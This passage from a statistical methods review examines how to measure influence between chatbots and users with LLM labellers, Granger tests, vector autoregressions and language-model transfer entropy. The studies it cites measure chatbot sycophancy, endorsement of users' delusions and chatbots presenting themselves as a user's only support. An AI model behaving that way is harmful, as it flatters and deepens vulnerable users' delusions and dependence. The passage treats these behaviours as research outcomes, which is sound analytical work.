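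Intensity scores can also be unreliable in the middle of the scale. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) scored chatbot replies from 0, for steering the user toward other people, to 6, for presenting the chatbot as the user's only support. It measured agreement between human raters with alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.82 for extreme replies but about zero for ordinary replies in the middle of the scale.

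In Chen's test, showing AI judges more of the conversation did not reduce their disagreement by a statistically significant amount. The judges came from different model families and rated 84 replies that had scored between 2 and 4. Their scores differed by an average of 1.07 points when they saw only the reply, 0.98 when they also saw the user's previous message, and 1.06 when they saw the entire conversation. Chen concludes that the meaning of such a reply depends partly on the user's circumstances. For example, "I'm here with you" is harmless to someone with many friends but may deepen the dependence of someone with none.

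This is plausible, but the test was small and compared AI judges with each other, not with people. Part of the collapse also comes from how alpha is calculated. Alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the spread of scores among the items, so raters who typically differ by a point will look reliable on a set of 0s and 6s and unreliable on a set of 2s, 3s and 4s. Whatever the cause, this is a serious problem for a time series, because a relationship that slides slowly from one end of the scale to the other spends most of its time in the middle, where the scores are mostly noise. Chen therefore draws conclusions only from contrasts between the two ends.

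### How random errors weaken and move influence

Suppose a labeller makes mistakes that have nothing to do with what happened earlier in the conversation. It flags a share $r$ of the messages that really endorse a delusion (its recall) and a share $f$ of those that don't (its false-positive rate). If the true probability of endorsement is $p$, the probability of a positive label is

$$p^{*} = f + (r - f)\,p .$$

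Any difference between two true probabilities therefore shrinks by the factor $r - f$. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, prove a general version of this for linear effects and show the weakening in 1.25 million news-site comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. When they used the majority vote of a comment's raters, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to any other comment. With a single rater's votes, which contain more random error, the ratio fell to 1.63.

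We can roughly calculate $r - f$ for user messages from the figures Mehta and colleagues published. Their labeller flagged 15.3% of the messages. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that the human majority also considered delusional, was 0.67, and its recall was 0.80.

- Correctly flagged messages make up 0.67 × 15.3% = 10.3% of all user messages.
- These are 80% of the truly delusional ones, so the true rate is 10.3% / 0.80 = 12.8%.
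- Wrongly flagged messages make up the other 5.0%. They come from the 87.2% that are not delusional, so the false-positive rate is 5.0% / 87.2% = 5.8%.
- The factor is 0.80 − 0.058 = 0.74.

If an endorsing reply raised the true probability of a delusional answer from 10% to 30%, the probability estimated from the labels would rise from about 13% to 28%. The difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to 15, and the log-odds coefficient would fall from 1.35 to 0.94.

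The calculation assumes that the human majority is right, that the error rates are the same whatever the AI wrote before, and that the AI's own labels are correct. It also assumes that precision and recall in the validation sample hold for the whole set of logs, which is doubtful. The inventory's results for 20 user messages give exactly the same precision and recall. The model flagged 12 messages, 8 of them correctly, and missed 2 of the other 8. Half of the 20 were chosen because the model had flagged them, which inflates recall. Over all 28 codes, recall was 0.96 in the full sample but 0.76 among the messages drawn at random.

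For recall to be 0.80 in the whole set of logs, only 3% of the unflagged user messages could be delusional. Two out of eight is 25%, but eight messages are far too few to establish a rate, and some may have been borderline cases just below the cutoff. Still, if the true figure were 10%, recall would be 0.55 and the factor about 0.49, so the labels would show only about half of any real difference.

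Random labelling errors can also make an analysis attribute one speaker's influence to the other. Suppose the AI has no influence on the user. If a user's current message is delusional, their next one has a 60% chance of being delusional; otherwise the chance is 10%. The AI only mirrors the user, endorsing the delusion after 80% of delusional messages and 20% of the others. Suppose also that the labeller marked 1,000 user messages "no", but 200 of them were delusional.

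The AI endorsed the delusion after 160 of those 200 messages and after 160 of the other 800. Among these 320 cases, the user's next message is delusional 0.6 × 160 + 0.1 × 160 = 112 times, or 35%. Among the remaining 680, the figure is 0.6 × 40 + 0.1 × 640 = 88 times, or 13%. The user's recorded label is the same in both groups, so a regression would attribute the difference to the AI, even though the AI's reply only reflected what the user had written more accurately than the label did.

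*Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (2007) derives the same result for continuous series, showing that noise alone can make one series appear to drive another when only the second influences the first. Mehta and colleagues' labels are less accurate for users than for chatbots, where precision was 0.75 and recall was 0.82. Random error would therefore tend to make the human-to-self pathway look weaker and the AI-to-human pathway look stronger than they are.

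### How context creates influence

Errors that depend on the rest of the conversation are worse, because they can produce an effect where none exists. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 often mistook the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling slightly. In conversations between people and chatbots, "you" did not raise Haiku's false positives, so this error may not matter here. But other errors can distort a trend in the same way, and a kappa score doesn't reveal this. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 against the crowd could still report anything from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per level to a rise of 1.65.

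In a study of influence, the most worrying error of this kind comes from showing the labeller the preceding messages. Suppose the chatbot writes that the timetable confirms the hidden messages, and the man answers, "OK, I'll go to the bus station tomorrow." His message is an ordinary plan on its own, but a labeller that has just read the chatbot's reply may mark it as delusional, perhaps rightly. If the chatbot had called the numbers a coincidence, the same words would have received a 0. The user's label now depends partly on what the AI said, so a regression will show AI-to-human influence even though the man's words did not change. A labeller that flagged 4% of harmless user messages after neutral replies and 12% after endorsing ones would create a spurious effect of about 1.2 in log-odds.

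Researchers commonly label messages in context. *The Dynamics of Delusion* gave its labeller three earlier messages, and *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a study of charity appeals, gave its labeller up to five. Moore and colleagues give their judge the whole preceding history, which is less of a problem for their purpose of comparing how different models reply to the same history. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) used a model to label turns in overlapping chunks of 30, then resolved discontinuities between chunks. This smoothing may make neighbouring labels more alike than the messages are.

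Mehta and colleagues' labeling prompt tells the model to judge the target message and to use earlier ones only to clarify its meaning. The validation can't show whether the model followed this instruction, because the human raters saw the same three messages and could also have let the earlier ones affect their ratings.

Showing labelers the comment that a reply responds to can lower measured influence as well as raise it, so an analyst can't assume that leakage always exaggerates influence. Yue and Vance compared labels made with and without that comment. Seeing it raised the toxicity ratio from 2.48 to 3.36 for human raters but lowered it from 1.46 to 1.24 for Haiku, apparently because a toxic reply looks milder next to a toxic comment. The context may not explain the whole rise for human raters, because those who saw it also called far fewer replies toxic, and stricter standards raise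 the ratio by themselves.

### Getting better labels and using them honestly

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to hide the other speaker's messages from the labeller. But then the labeller can't tell what a user who writes "yes, exactly" is endorsing. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) likewise needed the two previous turns to distinguish a new claim from a reason for an earlier one. Showing the labeller only the speaker's own earlier messages helps in some cases, but it can inflate self-influence in the same way. A reasonable compromise is to label every message twice, with and without context, and fit the model to each set of labels. If the AI-to-human coefficient appears only with context, it comes from either leakage or short agreements such as "yes, exactly", and a person can read those messages to find out which.

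People should also double-code a random sample. In a study of influence, the sample should consist of short runs of consecutive messages, because a lag coefficient relates a user message, the AI's reply and the user's next message. Human labels for isolated messages can't correct that coefficient directly. If the analyst oversamples rare cases, the results need reweighting. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers checked a model's labels on 300 conversations, drawn equally from its three categories. They agreed with the model on 52% and 39% of the sample, and on an estimated 72% and 81% after reweighting to the actual mix of conversations.

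The last step is to account for labeling errors in the analysis. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error, so its confidence intervals leave out that uncertainty. One solution is to put the equation for $p^{*}$ into the likelihood, so that the model predicts true endorsements and treats the labels as imperfect measurements of them. *Vector Autoregressive Models With Measurement Errors for Testing Granger Causality* (2009) does the equivalent for continuous series. This works if the errors are random, but it can make estimates worse if the errors vary with the conversation. When Yue and Vance applied a standard correction for error rates to Haiku's labels, the false rise in toxicity more than doubled, to 2.02 points per level.

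Methods that compare the two sets of labels directly are safer. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises, use the model's labels for every message and then correct the estimate with human labels from a random subset. The paper adds that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of a yes or no, can make the corrected estimates more precise. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested such corrections on regressions. Without correction, 30 to 38% of tests found an effect that did not exist, compared with the intended 5%. One method reduced the rate to 5% with as few as 100 human labels. With 1,000 human labels, however, using only the human labels gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects.

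Correcting the labels cannot fix a bad definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulated a study with an incomplete codebook and found that the bias remained even as the labeller's error approached zero. If the code for delusions wrongly excludes a role-play that the user has come to believe, human raters who follow the codebook will exclude it too, and both sets of labels will miss the influence that led the user to believe it.

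## Vector autoregression and Granger tests

A vector autoregression (VAR) is the simplest model that contains all four pathways. It has one regression per speaker, which predicts that speaker's score from both speakers' past scores. Macroeconomists have the longest experience with these models, and Stock and Watson (2001), in *Vector Autoregressions*, judged them reliable for describing data and forecasting but less useful for working out the structure behind the data. VARs have much the same strengths and limits when applied to conversations.

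### One equation per speaker

Let $H_t$ be the score of the human's message in exchange $t$ and $A_t$ the score of the AI's reply in the same exchange. With one lag, the model is

$$H_t = c_H + b_{HH} H_{t-1} + b_{HA} A_{t-1} + e_t ,$$
$$A_t = c_A + b_{AH} H_t + b_{AA} A_{t-1} + u_t .$$

The coefficient $b_{HA}$ measures AI-to-human influence, $b_{AH}$ measures human-to-AI influence, and $b_{HH}$ and $b_{AA}$ measure self-influence. The intercepts $c_H$ and $c_A$ help set each speaker's usual level. The shocks $e_t$ and $u_t$ are what the equations do not predict.

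As in the model of married couples, the order of turns fixes the timing: $H_t$ can affect $A_t$, but not the reverse.

A transcript records every message in order, so the analyst knows which came first. Economists rarely have this advantage. Unemployment and interest rates may affect each other within the same quarter, and the analyst has to assume which moved first. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, suggested that many such "instantaneous" relationships would disappear if economists recorded the variables more often.

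Standard VAR software ignores the order of turns and puts only earlier exchanges on the right-hand side of both equations. Suppose that, apart from shocks, the truth is

$$H_t = 0.5\,H_{t-1} + 0.2\,A_{t-1}, \qquad A_t = 0.6\,H_t + 0.3\,A_{t-1} .$$

Substituting the user's equation into the AI's gives $A_t = 0.3\,H_{t-1} + 0.42\,A_{t-1}$, the equation the software would estimate. The estimated human-to-AI influence has halved and the AI's estimated self-influence has grown, although the conversation has not changed. The user's equation stays the same, so the error matters mainly to an analyst who wants to know which direction of influence is stronger.

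In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted equations that account for the order of turns. They studied 486 people who talked to fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama model, and had another language model score each message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) and for relationship-seeking (acting as a friend or social peer).

| Trait | AI to human | Human to self | Human to AI | AI to self |
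|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.057 | 0.17 | 0.151 | 0.39 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.074 | 0.31 | 0.139 | 0.46 |

All four cross-influences are statistically significant, and for both traits the user's message predicts the AI's reply better than the AI's reply predicts the user's next message. The AI-to-human figures may be too high, because the scoring model was given the conversation so far. A user's sycophancy is also partly defined by what the AI has just written, since the user has to be agreeing with or praising something. When GPT-4o simulated the users, the human-to-AI coefficient for sycophancy became negative (−0.084), so a VAR fitted to simulated users may give the wrong sign for an effect.

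### The Granger test

In Granger's original definition, one series causes another if we can predict the second better with all the information in the universe than with all of it except the first series. He called this requirement "completely unreal" and replaced it with a chosen set of series. He also warned that a series left out of the set could produce spurious causality, which is the problem of hidden common causes.

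To test for AI-to-human influence, the analyst fits the user's equation twice. The full model contains $p$ lags of both series:

$$H_t = c + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j H_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \gamma_j A_{t-j} + e_t .$$

The restricted model leaves out all the AI's terms. The null hypothesis is that $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_p$ are all zero, and the analyst tests them together with an F-test or the likelihood-ratio test described earlier. The usual threshold for the likelihood-ratio test rises from 3.84 with one lag to 5.99 with two and 7.81 with three. A test of human-to-AI influence works the same way, except that the restricted model must also leave out $H_t$, the message the AI is answering.

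A significant result shows that the AI's past replies improve the forecast, but not by how much. *Estimation of Granger causality through Artificial Neural Networks* uses a common measure of strength, the logarithm of the ratio of the restricted model's error variance to the full model's. It is zero when the AI's past replies don't improve the forecast. Transfer entropy extends the same comparison from the average error to the whole distribution of possible next messages.

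**Choosing the lags.** The *User's Guide* for the statistics program EViews recommends using more lags rather than fewer, up to the longest time over which one series could plausibly help predict the other. Using too few can make one series appear to influence the other when it doesn't. Suppose a user's messages depend on what he wrote two exchanges ago, and the AI mirrors him. A model with one lag omits that older message, but the AI's last reply still carries traces of it, so the reply gets a positive coefficient.

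However, extra lags leave less usable data, which matters most in short conversations. With three lags, a conversation of seven exchanges provides only four usable ones. Analysts often choose the number of lags with an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises each additional coefficient. The scores are comparable only if the candidate models use the same exchanges. It is also worth checking whether the result holds with one more lag than the criterion selects.

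**Checking stationarity.** A series is stationary if its average, its variance and its correlation with its own past stay the same over time. Granger tests assume stationarity because a shared trend can look like influence.

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 334 people hold three short conversations each with GPT-4 on assigned topics, such as gratitude or a time they felt depressed, and then scored the sentiment of every message from 0 to 10. Each speaker's previous sentiment predicted the other's with a coefficient of 0.35, compared with 0.21 for the effect of users' previous sentiment on their own and 0.18 for the chatbot's. But on negative topics the users' sentiment rose by 0.94 points per exchange and the chatbot's by 0.82, and the regressions contain no term for this trend. Someone who has just described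 the worst moment of a depression will probably write something less bleak next, regardless of the chatbot's reply.

Heffner and colleagues also found that the chatbot's share of the explained variation in users' sentiment was higher on negative topics (68.6%) than on positive ones (46.1%). They conclude that the chatbot has more impact when the topic is negative. That may be true, but sentiment climbed on the negative topics, so a shared trend would produce the same pattern.

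The simplest check is to plot the average score by exchange number and compare the coefficients from early and late exchanges. If there is a trend, the analyst can add the exchange number to the regression or replace each score with its change since the previous exchange, as *MixBench-TS* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, does before its Granger tests. But if the AI's replies make a user's delusion escalate, the trend is the effect being studied, and either adjustment would remove evidence of it. A result that appears only without the adjustment is therefore ambiguous, and a study should report results both with and without it.

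**Testing on new data.** Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argued that a Granger test should rest mainly on forecasts of data not used to fit the model. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising has no effect on consumption, and they found some evidence that consumption affects advertising. With chat logs, an analyst can do this kind of test by fitting both models to some people's conversations and comparing their forecasts of other people's conversations.

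### Following one reply through the loop

Whelan (2025) introduces impulse responses in *Vector Autoregressions* with a single series, $y_t = \rho y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. After a shock of 1, the series follows the path 1, $\rho$, $\rho^2$ and so on, so the effect fades faster when $\rho$ is small. With two speakers, the shock also passes back and forth between them.

Return to the example in which $H_t = 0.5\,H_{t-1} + 0.2\,A_{t-1}$ and $A_t = 0.6\,H_t + 0.3\,A_{t-1}$. If one AI reply scores 1 higher than it otherwise would:

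- The user's next score rises by 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The AI's answer to it rises by 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.42.
- The user's following score rises by 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.18, and the AI's by 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.24.
- The user's third score rises by 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.14.

The increases keep shrinking. Let $S_H$ and $S_A$ be the sums of all the increases in the user's and the AI's scores, with the original 1 included in $S_A$. The equations then give $S_H = 0.5\,S_H + 0.2\,S_A$ and $S_A = 1 + 0.6\,S_H + 0.3\,S_A$, so $S_A$ is about 2.17 and $S_H$ about 0.87.

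The coefficient of 0.2 is less than a quarter of this total because it covers only the next message. If only the user's self-influence carried the effect forward, the total would be 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40. The AI's self-influence raises it to 0.57, because one higher reply makes later replies higher too. The remaining 0.30 comes from the AI's reactions to the user's higher scores. The total is summed over many messages, and no single message rises by more than 0.20.

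The same calculation shows how little the two speakers amplify each other in the PRISM-X results. Kirk and colleagues describe sycophancy between people and models as "mutually reinforcing", which fits the two positive coefficients. By their estimates, a reply that scores 1 point higher for sycophancy raises the user's later scores by a total of 0.115 points, compared with 0.113 if the AI did not react to the user at all. For relationship-seeking, the two totals are 0.204 and 0.199. The AI's reactions to the user add almost nothing because each pass through the feedback loop multiplies two small coefficients.

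Another result from the same experiment is consistent with this. Every participant talked to several models, and the fine-tuned ones scored about 0.5 points higher for sycophancy. The coefficients imply that this difference would raise users' own sycophancy by only 0.03 points, and Kirk and colleagues found that users' sycophancy did not differ significantly between models.

### Many short conversations

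An influence can be substantial and still hard to detect. In the worked example, if both speakers' shocks have a variance of 1, leaving out the AI's past raises the error variance of the user's forecast by less than 5%. A Granger test would need about 180 exchanges to have an 80% chance of detecting the influence. The median conversation in the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied has about seven exchanges.

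Analysts therefore pool conversations, fitting one pair of equations to all of them and making sure that no lag crosses from one conversation into the next. But if users differ from one another, pooling can make the AI appear to influence them when it doesn't. Suppose half the users average 2 on a delusion scale and half average 8, and the AI's replies to each group have the same average as that group's messages. Individual messages vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and nothing carries over from one message to the next. A pooled regression predicting the user's next message would give a coefficient of 0.47 to both the user's last message and the AI's last reply, because each helps to indicate which group the user belongs to. With enough messages, the Granger test would be highly significant.

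The standard remedy is to give each person a separate intercept, so that the regression compares each person with their own usual level. An intercept for each conversation also removes whatever stays constant within a conversation, such as its topic. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) uses person intercepts and a time trend to test all 20 directed pairs among five measures of people's relationship with an AI, session by session.

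Separate intercepts cause a problem of their own in short series, which economists call Nickell bias after Stephen Nickell, who analysed it in 1981. Estimating an intercept amounts to subtracting a person's average score, and that average includes later messages. One unusually high message raises the average and makes its neighbours look low by comparison, which hides some of the real carry-over. If the true self-influence is $\rho$ and each series has $T$ exchanges with a predecessor, the estimate is too low by roughly

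$$\frac{1+\rho}{T-1} .$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and seven exchanges, $T$ is 6 and the estimate is about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Adding more conversations of the same length doesn't reduce this bias. The cross-influence coefficients are also biased, in a direction that is harder to predict because the AI's replies respond to the user.

This bias is a good reason to prefer person intercepts when people have long histories. The 19 people in the study by Mehta and colleagues wrote about 9,500 messages each on average, so person intercepts would cause almost no bias, while conversation intercepts would cause a lot. When every series is short, economists often model changes between exchanges and use older scores as instruments. Another option is a random intercept, which treats people's usual levels as draws from a common distribution. Kirk and colleagues used one for participants, after finding that conversation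 intercepts explained under 1% of the variance. But the usual version assumes that a person's level is unrelated to the predictors. Because the predictors include that person's last message, this assumption fails, and estimates of self-influence tend to be too high.

Psychologists have had the same argument about surveys that question people repeatedly. In 2015 Ellen Hamaker and colleagues criticised the standard cross-lagged panel model, which resembles a pooled VAR, for mixing stable differences between people with changes within a person. Their alternative splits each score into a stable part and a temporary deviation, and applies the lagged equations only to the deviations:

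$$H_{it} = \mu_i + \tilde H_{it}, \qquad \tilde H_{it} = b_{HH}\tilde H_{i,t-1} + b_{HA}\tilde A_{i,t-1} + e_{it} .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is person $i$'s usual level, and the AI's scores have a similar split. The coefficient $b_{HA}$ now measures whether a person's next message scores higher than usual after the AI endorses their delusion more than it usually does. This is closer to what most readers mean by influence. However, it leaves out any slow effect that has changed the person's usual level, and if a chatbot endorses the delusion in every reply, there is no variation from which to estimate an effect.

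People may also differ in how strongly they respond. An average $b_{HA}$ of 0.2 could mean that everyone has a coefficient of 0.2, or that one person in five has a coefficient of 1 and the others are unaffected. The second is much more worrying. A multilevel model lets the coefficients vary between people and estimates their spread. It also pulls the estimates for people with few messages toward the average. With 19 people, though, the estimate of the spread will be rough.

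### Yes/no labels

A linear equation can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, so it is a poor fit for yes/no labels. *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality* (Chamberlain, 1982) replaces linear prediction with conditional independence for such data. Under this definition, the AI's replies do not cause the user's messages if the user's next message is independent of the AI's past replies, given the user's own past messages.

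In practice, analysts usually model the log-odds. With $h_t$ and $a_t$ equal to 1 when a message endorses the delusion, and invented coefficients, the two equations might be

$$\log\frac{\Pr(h_t=1)}{\Pr(h_t=0)} = -2.2 + 1.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.8\,a_{t-1} ,$$
$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_t=1)}{\Pr(a_t=0)} = -1.5 + 2.0\,h_t + 1.0\,a_{t-1} .$$

The Granger test compares the likelihood of the user's equation with and without the AI's term. That term's coefficient is 0.8, but its effect on probability depends on the user's last message. An endorsement by the AI raises the probability that the user's next message is delusional from 10% to 20% if the last one was harmless, and from 33% to 52% if it was already delusional.

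For the same reason, the impulse response depends on the starting point, and the analyst has to calculate or simulate it from both equations. After a harmless message, the AI's endorsement adds 10 percentage points to the user's next message and about 6 to the one after that.

Using a separate intercept for each conversation is also more awkward here. If the user never endorses the delusion, an intercept of minus infinity fits the conversation perfectly, so the conversation contributes nothing to an estimate based on changes within conversations. This is probably true of many short conversations, because most user messages do not endorse a delusion.

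### Two studies of alignment and mirroring

Many studies of dialogue use regressions that resemble one equation of a VAR. Mitiaeva and Xiao fitted next-turn regressions to 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. They used the moral language and politeness markers in one turn to predict the similarity of adjacent turns one step later. Their models control for current similarity and give each conversation a random intercept.

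Hedges, apologies and other softeners predicted more similarity between people (a coefficient of 0.303) but less when the chatbot used them (−0.470). Language that gives the other party room to shape the exchange predicted more similarity in both settings (0.204 between people and 0.416 with the chatbot). Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest that linguistic devices that sustain cooperation between people can have the opposite effect with an AI.

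The outcome is a poor measure of influence on the user because it depends on both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. Under the paper's indexing, the features of a chatbot turn predict how similar the user's next message is to the chatbot's reply to that message. If similarity falls, the chatbot may have moved away from the user. The paper also has no reverse equation. The regression therefore supports a forecast of the similarity between the two messages, but not the paper's suggestion that users move toward the chatbot when it uses the language of purity.

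The effects are also small. The coefficient of −0.470 applies to softeners per word, so four more softeners in every 100 words would lower a similarity of 0.38 to about 0.376. Mitiaeva and Xiao put more emphasis on their finding that current similarity predicts the next value nine times as strongly with an AI as between people, and conclude that conversations with an AI tend to stay where they began. But the coefficient with an AI is only 0.084, so less than 1% of a disturbance would remain after two steps. Stable differences between conversations are a better explanation, since the variance of the conversation intercepts is 1.10 with the AI and 0.02 between people.

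In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied how closely companion chatbots mirror their users' emotions. They extracted more than 30,000 conversations, with a median length of five turns, from screenshots posted on Reddit. They used a classifier to score each turn for eight emotions, then regressed the chatbot's score for each emotion on the user's score in the preceding turn. Every slope was positive, from 0.068 for surprise to 0.333 for joy.

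This regression leaves out the chatbot's own earlier turns, so it is not a Granger test. It estimates something like $b_{AH}$ in the AI's equation without the $b_{AA}$ term, which can inflate the estimate. In the worked example, again with shock variances of 1, regressing $A_t$ on $H_t$ alone gives 0.79 instead of 0.6, because the user's message partly reflects what the AI wrote before. The random effect that Chu and colleagues include for each conversation may absorb some of this inflation, but not all.

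They also found that the emotional paths of users and the chatbots they talked to were more alike than those of randomly paired users and chatbots. This rules out a chatbot that responds to everyone in the same way, but it doesn't show that the speakers adapt to each other turn by turn, because two speakers on the same sad topic would also follow similar paths.

The slopes are good evidence that a chatbot's tone correlates with the tone of the message it answers, at least in conversations that people chose to share. They do not estimate AI-to-human influence. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that users may align with chatbots too, and report that the user was the first to express an emotion strongly for seven of the eight emotions. The conversations had a median of five turns, so a slower influence of the chatbot on the user would have had little time to appear.

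## Transfer entropy measured with a language model

A Granger test on labelled messages can find only the influence that the labels capture. If the analyst labels messages only for delusions and the chatbot changes how the user talks about his family, the test will miss that change. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, needs only probabilities, so an analyst can apply it to the words themselves by using probabilities from a language model.

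### Bits of improved prediction

An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. Let $X_t$ be the next message of one speaker (the target), $X^-$ the target's earlier messages, and $Y^-$ the earlier messages of the other speaker (the source). The transfer entropy from source to target is

$$T_{Y \to X} = E\left[\log_2 \frac{p(X_t \mid X^-, Y^-)}{p(X_t \mid X^-)}\right].$$

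Transfer entropy is the average number of bits by which the source's past lowers the surprisal of the target's next message once the target's own past is known. It is zero if the source's past doesn't improve the prediction.

Transfer entropy values are often small, so even a doubled risk can look negligible in bits. In the earlier example with yes/no labels, an endorsing reply raised the probability that the user's next message was delusional from 10% to 20%. If the AI endorses the delusion half the time, the transfer entropy is 0.014 bits, out of 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the user's label.

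Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the two measures are the same for series with a joint normal distribution, apart from a factor of 2. In bits,

$$T_{Y \to X} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\text{error variance without the source's past}}{\text{error variance with it}} .$$

In the VAR example where leaving out the AI's past raised the error variance by less than 5%, the transfer entropy is below 0.04 bits per message.

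For other kinds of data, transfer entropy can detect effects that a linear Granger test misses. Suppose that after a chatbot endorses a user's belief, he is equally likely to commit to it further or back away. His average score doesn't change, so the linear test finds nothing. But his next message is harder to predict after an endorsing reply than after other replies, so the transfer entropy is positive. However, transfer entropy has no sign, so unlike a regression coefficient, it can't distinguish a chatbot that encourages a belief from one that discourages it. Barnett and colleagues add that it is harder to estimate and to test for significance than Granger causality.

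### Scoring a message twice

Estimating these probabilities by counting is hopeless for text, because people almost never send the same message after the same history. A language model can assign a probability to any message after any history. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use this ability to calculate what they call semantic transfer entropy:

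1. Give a language model the conversation up to and including the target's message, and record the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in that message.
2. Block attention, the mechanism by which the model uses earlier tokens to predict later ones, from the target's message to the source's recent messages. Leave everything else in place.
3. Record the probabilities again.
4. Add up the differences in log-probability and divide by the number of tokens, which gives a score in bits per token.
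5. Average over all of the target's messages.

"Recent" means within a lag window, which was 5 or 16 turns in their experiments. They block the source's messages instead of deleting them because deletion would change the model's representation of every later message.

In a variation on the receipts example, the chatbot suggests checking a bus timetable and the man later writes "The timetable proves it". The invented probabilities might be:

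| Token | With the chatbot's messages | Without them | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| timetable | 0.32 | 0.02 | 4 |
| proves | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |
| it | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1 |

The gains sum to 4 bits, or 1.0 bit per token. Most of that comes from "timetable", which would contribute just as much if he had written that the timetable disproves it.

The analyst no longer has to choose a label, but the choice of language model and lag window can still affect the result. The blocking is also incomplete. The model processed the target's earlier messages with full access to the source's, so its representations of the target's messages still contain information about what the source wrote.

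### Three experiments

Goodall and colleagues began with 3,000 synthetic 20-turn conversations. They prompted GPT-5 nano to write both sides of an argument and to make each speaker either cognitively rigid or flexible. Scores averaged 0.52 bits per token when the source was flexible and 0.46 when the source was rigid, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

They then analysed 300 conversations between people from the corpus that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected for *Persuasion for Good*. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned one person in each pair to persuade the other to donate to a children's charity. The score was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction, and it was higher from persuader to persuadee in 98% of the conversations.

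The last set was 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons for change. The therapist-to-client score averaged 1.62 in 23 low-quality sessions and 0.76 in 110 high-quality ones. Goodall and colleagues suggest that poor therapists steer the client, while good ones follow the client's lead. The sessions come from demonstration videos, according to *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI* (2023), which documents the corpus, although Goodall and colleagues describe them as naturally occurring. The people in the low-quality videos were demonstrating bad counselling, which may have exaggerated the difference in scores.

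The main results had the same direction when Goodall and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models, though the counselling difference narrowly missed significance with Phi-3 (p = 0.055). All values are in bits per token:

| Source and target | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3 mini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible to rigid speaker | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Rigid to flexible speaker | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
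| Persuader to persuadee | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.61 |
| Persuadee to persuader | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Therapist to client, low-quality sessions | 1.62 | 1.19 | 1.75 |
| Therapist to client, high-quality sessions | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

### Predictable replies and changed minds

The score measures how much the source's words help predict the target's words, not whether they change the target's mind. The question "Do you have kids?" makes the answer easy to predict without persuading anyone, and a moving story might persuade someone to donate without making their next sentence easy to predict.

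The persuasion results support this. Scores were lower in conversations where the persuader told a personal story (by 0.51 standard deviations), appealed to the charity's credibility (0.45), started with a small request (0.40) or explained how donating worked (0.39). Goodall and colleagues interpret these strategies as self-contained content that does little to predict the reply. Conversation length may also contribute to the lower scores, because longer conversations are more likely to include any given strategy and the persuader's score was highest near the start.

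The persuader's score did not predict whether the other person donated (p = 0.84). Explaining how donating worked was associated with more donations and a lower score, but persuaders may have explained it mainly to people who were already willing to donate.

The synthetic conversations raise a similar doubt. The main analysis found no effect of the target's style (p = 0.92), although the prompt defined rigidity as difficulty in changing when faced with new information, which should make rigid speakers harder to influence. Only the source's style had an effect, perhaps because flexible speakers wrote things that were easier to answer specifically.

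A shared topic or another hidden cause can also raise the score, as it can in a Granger test. Goodall and colleagues recommend calling it "directed predictive coupling" where possible.

### Could the mask create the asymmetry?

A ratio of 34 to 1 is surprising for two people who are answering each other. Goodall and colleagues checked some alternative explanations. With the full conversation available, the two roles' messages were about equally predictable (3.94 bits per token for persuaders and 3.99 for persuadees), so the persuadees' text was not simply harder to predict. A regression that controls for message length and surprisal still finds a difference of 2.2 bits per token between the roles, though its sign is the opposite of what the stated coding implies. They also shuffled the order of messages, but only to choose the lag window.

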